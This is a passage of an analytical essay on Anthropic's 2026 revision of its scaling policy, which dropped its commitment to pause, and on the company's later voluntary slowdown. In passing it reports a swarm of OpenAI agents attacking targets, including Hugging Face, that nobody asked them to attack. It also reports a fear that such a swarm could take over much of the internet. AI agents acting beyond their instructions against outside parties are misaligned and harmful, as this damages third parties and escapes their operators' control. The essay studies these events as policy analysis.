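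Anthropic had also hoped that its thresholds would prompt governments to act, but federal policy had moved toward competitiveness and growth. Finally, it thought the safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited the research organization RAND, which found that stopping the most capable states from stealing model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

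In the policy, Anthropic presented these points as a collective action problem. It argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

That admission matters because the exception in the old policy already covered rivals who went ahead without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could have kept its promise until a rival did so and then used the exception, but it rewrote the rule before that happened. It thereby avoided the burdens of invoking the escape clause, which would have included lobbying the government for action and conceding that it was lowering its own safeguards.

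Karnofsky has defended that choice. He doubts that invoking the clause would have caused useful alarm, because the evidence of danger would probably still have been unclear. He thought other companies might just have learned that they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient. In his view, a planned revision sent a better message than a last-minute exception.

His main reason for the change was that the old policy had design flaws. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, perhaps for years, and he saw little public benefit in that. He felt that staff were under enormous pressure to conclude that models fell short of the threshold. He believes they made no unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He says the change was not prompted by catastrophic risk from the models of early 2026, which he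 didn't think was high, or by the lack of regulation, which he didn't regard as recent news.

This is how motivated reasoning looks from inside a lab, and it is the best argument for the revision. But Anthropic could instead have kept its commitment to pause and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky replies that outside review was still an experiment in early 2026, and that few organizations were both qualified and independent.

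By his account, he began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened. During that year, anyone who joined Anthropic or defended it because of its promise to pause was relying on a commitment that a senior figure was working to remove. That doesn't make the decision wrong, and a long internal argument is better than a hasty one. But Anthropic could easily have announced that the policy was under review.

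### What replaced it

Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved strong protection against state-backed theft into the industry-wide category. It kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards as its own commitment and added four others.

| Replacement | What Anthropic committed to | Could it stop a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Publish ambitious safety goals and grade its own progress | No, since the goals aren't binding |
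| Risk Reports | Assess the risk from its models every three to six months, including some it uses only internally | Only if its leaders decide to stop |
| External review | Let outsiders criticize certain reports in public | No |
| Commitments about competitors | Delay if it is clearly ahead, or if all its close rivals can show strong safety | Yes, in those two situations |

The commitment in the last row is the closest to the old pause. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is near one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match them or delay until it can. Anthropic also makes a weaker promise to adopt a rival's better safeguard where the cost is similar, which does not necessarily involve a delay.

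Neither commitment to delay covers the situation Anthropic is most likely to face, in which several labs are a few months apart and at least one has weak safeguards. The company may then go ahead. If it justifies doing so by pointing to the risk that others already create, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation, and both the board and the outside trustees must approve the report. These requirements are a kind of invocation cost, mostly paperwork and embarrassment, which Karnofsky thinks can influence a company quite a lot.

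Williams and Freund describe the shift as a change in Anthropic's default level of safeguards. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals adopt strong ones. The two rules could in theory produce the same safeguards, but when nobody is sure what rivals are doing, the old rule required the stronger safeguards and the new one doesn't.

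Their first reaction was somewhat negative, but it improved as they studied the details. They never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and preferred an honest policy to a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They valued the risk reports because no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Still, Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggested Anthropic could also have promised minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. That would have been a small pledge to reallocate resources, and rivals' behavior would have been a poor excuse for omitting it.

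Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had seen a draft and reacted with more worry in *TIME*. He found the change understandable, but took it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities. He feared that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that caused alarm.

People had treated the pause as a binding promise and Anthropic had let them, so Mowshowitz argued that they should trust its next promises less, even if the new policy was an improvement. The escape clause only partly answers this objection. Karnofsky himself accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and a company that benefits from a generous reading of its promise can't fairly rely on the footnote later.

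### Where the tests disagree

The tests for judging a change to a pledge give a mixed answer for version 3.0.

| Test | What the record shows | Which way it points |
|---|---|---|
| Did the policy name the reason in advance? | Yes, but its condition hadn't been met | Unclear |
| Was the evidence new? | The trouble with testing was; the difficulty of acting alone wasn't | Mixed |
| Did the timing suit the company? | The higher thresholds were getting close | Opportunistic |
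| Did the reasons support so large a change? | Only in part | Opportunistic |
| Did Anthropic offer a substitute? | Yes, for disclosure; only in two situations for the pause | Mostly justified |
| Did it act on the reason elsewhere? | Some support for regulation, but less than its own logic required | Unclear in February |
| Would it have tightened on opposite evidence? | It had applied ASL-3 as a precaution when its tests were ambiguous | Justified |

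Anthropic wrote in February that it had recognized from the start that some of the later safeguards would be difficult or impossible for one company to implement alone. It had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time they were needed. By its own account, then, Anthropic foresaw the problem, and the new information was that governments weren't ready to help. How far that justifies revising the policy depends on how likely Anthropic thought government action was in 2023, and it hasn't published a forecast from that time.

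The timing of the revision is the strongest sign of opportunism. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to produce an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the main risks from misaligned models. Version 3.0 removed the threshold and the obligation. But also on 10 February, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, as it had promised to do without waiting for a model to cross the threshold. It was therefore already doing much of the work that it stopped requiring. And if Karnofsky had been arguing for the revision for a year, nobody timed it to follow the February statement.

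The commitment to pause would have required a larger sacrifice later. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's new threshold for AI research, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, is how it previously defined its highest threshold. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed theft at that point. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching it within two years. They therefore dropped the pause before it required any sacrifice, but with a fair idea of when it would.

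The reasons also don't justify the whole change. Ambiguous tests are a reason to improve the triggers or let someone else judge them, but they don't show that a company should carry on once it knows a model is dangerous. Being unable to stop the most capable states supports making a smaller promise about security, but it has little bearing on whether to pause over a model that pursues harmful goals. Only the competition argument applies to every kind of pause, and the old policy already had an exception for competition.

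Version 3.0 was partly a justified revision. Anthropic had learned that its thresholds were hard to apply and put pressure on the people applying them, and it was right to say so before a crisis. But it used those lessons to support a broader retreat than they justified. Anthropic was much more open about this change than about the May 2025 footnote, though it also gave up much more this time.

### The slowdown of autumn 2026

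In September, seven months after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

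The essay closely followed the logic of version 3.0. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own but relied on coordination among companies and governments to limit the pace of progress. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares, and argued against leaving the industry to regulate itself. A slowdown that binds every company does help the leader keep its lead.

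The old pledge would have begun to bind in November. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share sale to say that it had met its threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In a document dated the day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hadn't met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true.

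This case gives some support to Karnofsky's argument. Under the old policy, declaring the threshold met nine days before the largest stock offering on record could have forced Anthropic to stop. The new policy let it make that declaration early, based on forecasts, and go ahead with the sale. Securities law may also explain the early declaration, since a company can be sued for hiding a known risk from investors. Painter's fear has some support too. Anthropic declared in an amendment to a financial document that it had passed what used to be its most serious threshold for AI research, and nothing in its policy required it to stop.

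Even so, on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced the pretraining delay of at least six weeks. The main aims were to secure the next model's weights and improve its alignment, and he said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company could extend the delay if its progress by January isn't good enough. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

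Nolan reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff in recent months from training and running models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no set return date, and was moving more than 100 others. This is a real rise in the share of labor that goes to safety, made without any pledge. Its size is hard to judge without knowing how many researchers Anthropic has. If about 150 people moved, the share would rise by 10 percentage points in a research staff of 1,500 but by only 3 in a staff of 5,000. Some of the work, such as protecting the weights, might not count as safety research under a strict definition.

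### Does the slowdown vindicate the revision?

Anthropic's defenders can point out that it paused even though no rule required it to. It had stated in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and eight months later it did. A company that had dropped the promise only to avoid slowing down would presumably have kept going. The delay also hurts Anthropic's own lead, and a leader gains nothing obvious from stopping alone, which answers part of Karpf's suspicion.

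Amodei's requests to lawmakers also fit the collective action argument. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him calling for "blocking the training or deployment" of models whose capabilities outrun their safety. That is close to the promise Anthropic gave up, except that the law would apply it to everyone. In February, Williams and Freund complained that the company's advocacy lagged behind its own reasoning, but by November that complaint was much weaker. Amodei also opposed a federal law that would stop states from going further, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with him on this.

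However, people want a pledge for the times when a company would rather not act. The November delay shows that Anthropic will slow down when its leaders think it wise, which few critics had denied. It doesn't show what they would do if they had a strong commercial reason to think otherwise. Mowshowitz reads the record as showing that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

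A lab with full discretion can also move in the right direction but not far enough. In the worked example, when the best safety share was 70 percent, the tempted lab still raised its share from 40 to 60 percent. Anthropic's 14-day wait is only about a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for the whole industry. He may be right that a longer wait makes sense only if rivals wait too, but a lab that wanted to look careful while giving up little would choose a similar wait.

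The announcement may have been less of a sacrifice than it seemed. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened afterward, and its new investors had already paid $81 billion. The company was also under pressure. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of the offering, several prominent safety researchers had broken with it, and a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Even an opportunistic company might have chosen to show some caution then.

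Suppose a lab whose February revision was justified had a 60 percent chance of slowing down like this within the year, and an opportunistic lab had a 30 percent chance. An observer who thought the two equally likely in February would now put the probability that the revision was justified at 67 percent. If the protests and the prospect of new laws raised the opportunistic lab's chance to 50 percent, that probability would be only 55 percent. The slowdown is good news about Anthropic's leaders, but it is fairly weak evidence about the February decision.

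### What nobody could have known in February

Some of the evidence that now counts in Anthropic's favor didn't exist when it changed the policy. In February, observers could see the list of substitutes but couldn't yet tell whether Anthropic would deliver them. Since then, Anthropic has launched the ambitious security projects on its roadmap. It also published a second *Risk Report* in August, about six months after the first, with a section on how the policy had changed in between.

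Anthropic has also finished one of the harder goals early. It had promised to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its public bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. It was only moderately confident of doing this by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic graded this result itself, but it would have had little reason to finish early if the roadmap were only cover for dropping the pause.

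But other facts make the loss of the pause look more serious. In February, nobody outside Anthropic could be sure that the doubling threshold was less than nine months away, or that agents would soon attack outside companies on their own initiative. Had people known, they might have pressed Anthropic to keep the pause for one more year.

The February decision should be judged on what was known when Anthropic made it, not on events that nobody foresaw or on the company's good behavior afterward. Critics could reasonably have asked at the time for more evidence about the decision, such as Anthropic's 2023 forecasts of government action and the board papers on the alternatives it rejected. They could also have asked for terms on which the pause would return. Anthropic could still supply all of these.

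Amodei writes that he hopes to formalize the voluntary steps "over time". Until he does, the next real evidence may come in January, when Anthropic decides whether to extend the delay. If a rival has just released a stronger model and Anthropic still waits because its security work isn't finished, it will have held back under competitive pressure, as the promise was meant to ensure, without a promise requiring it to.
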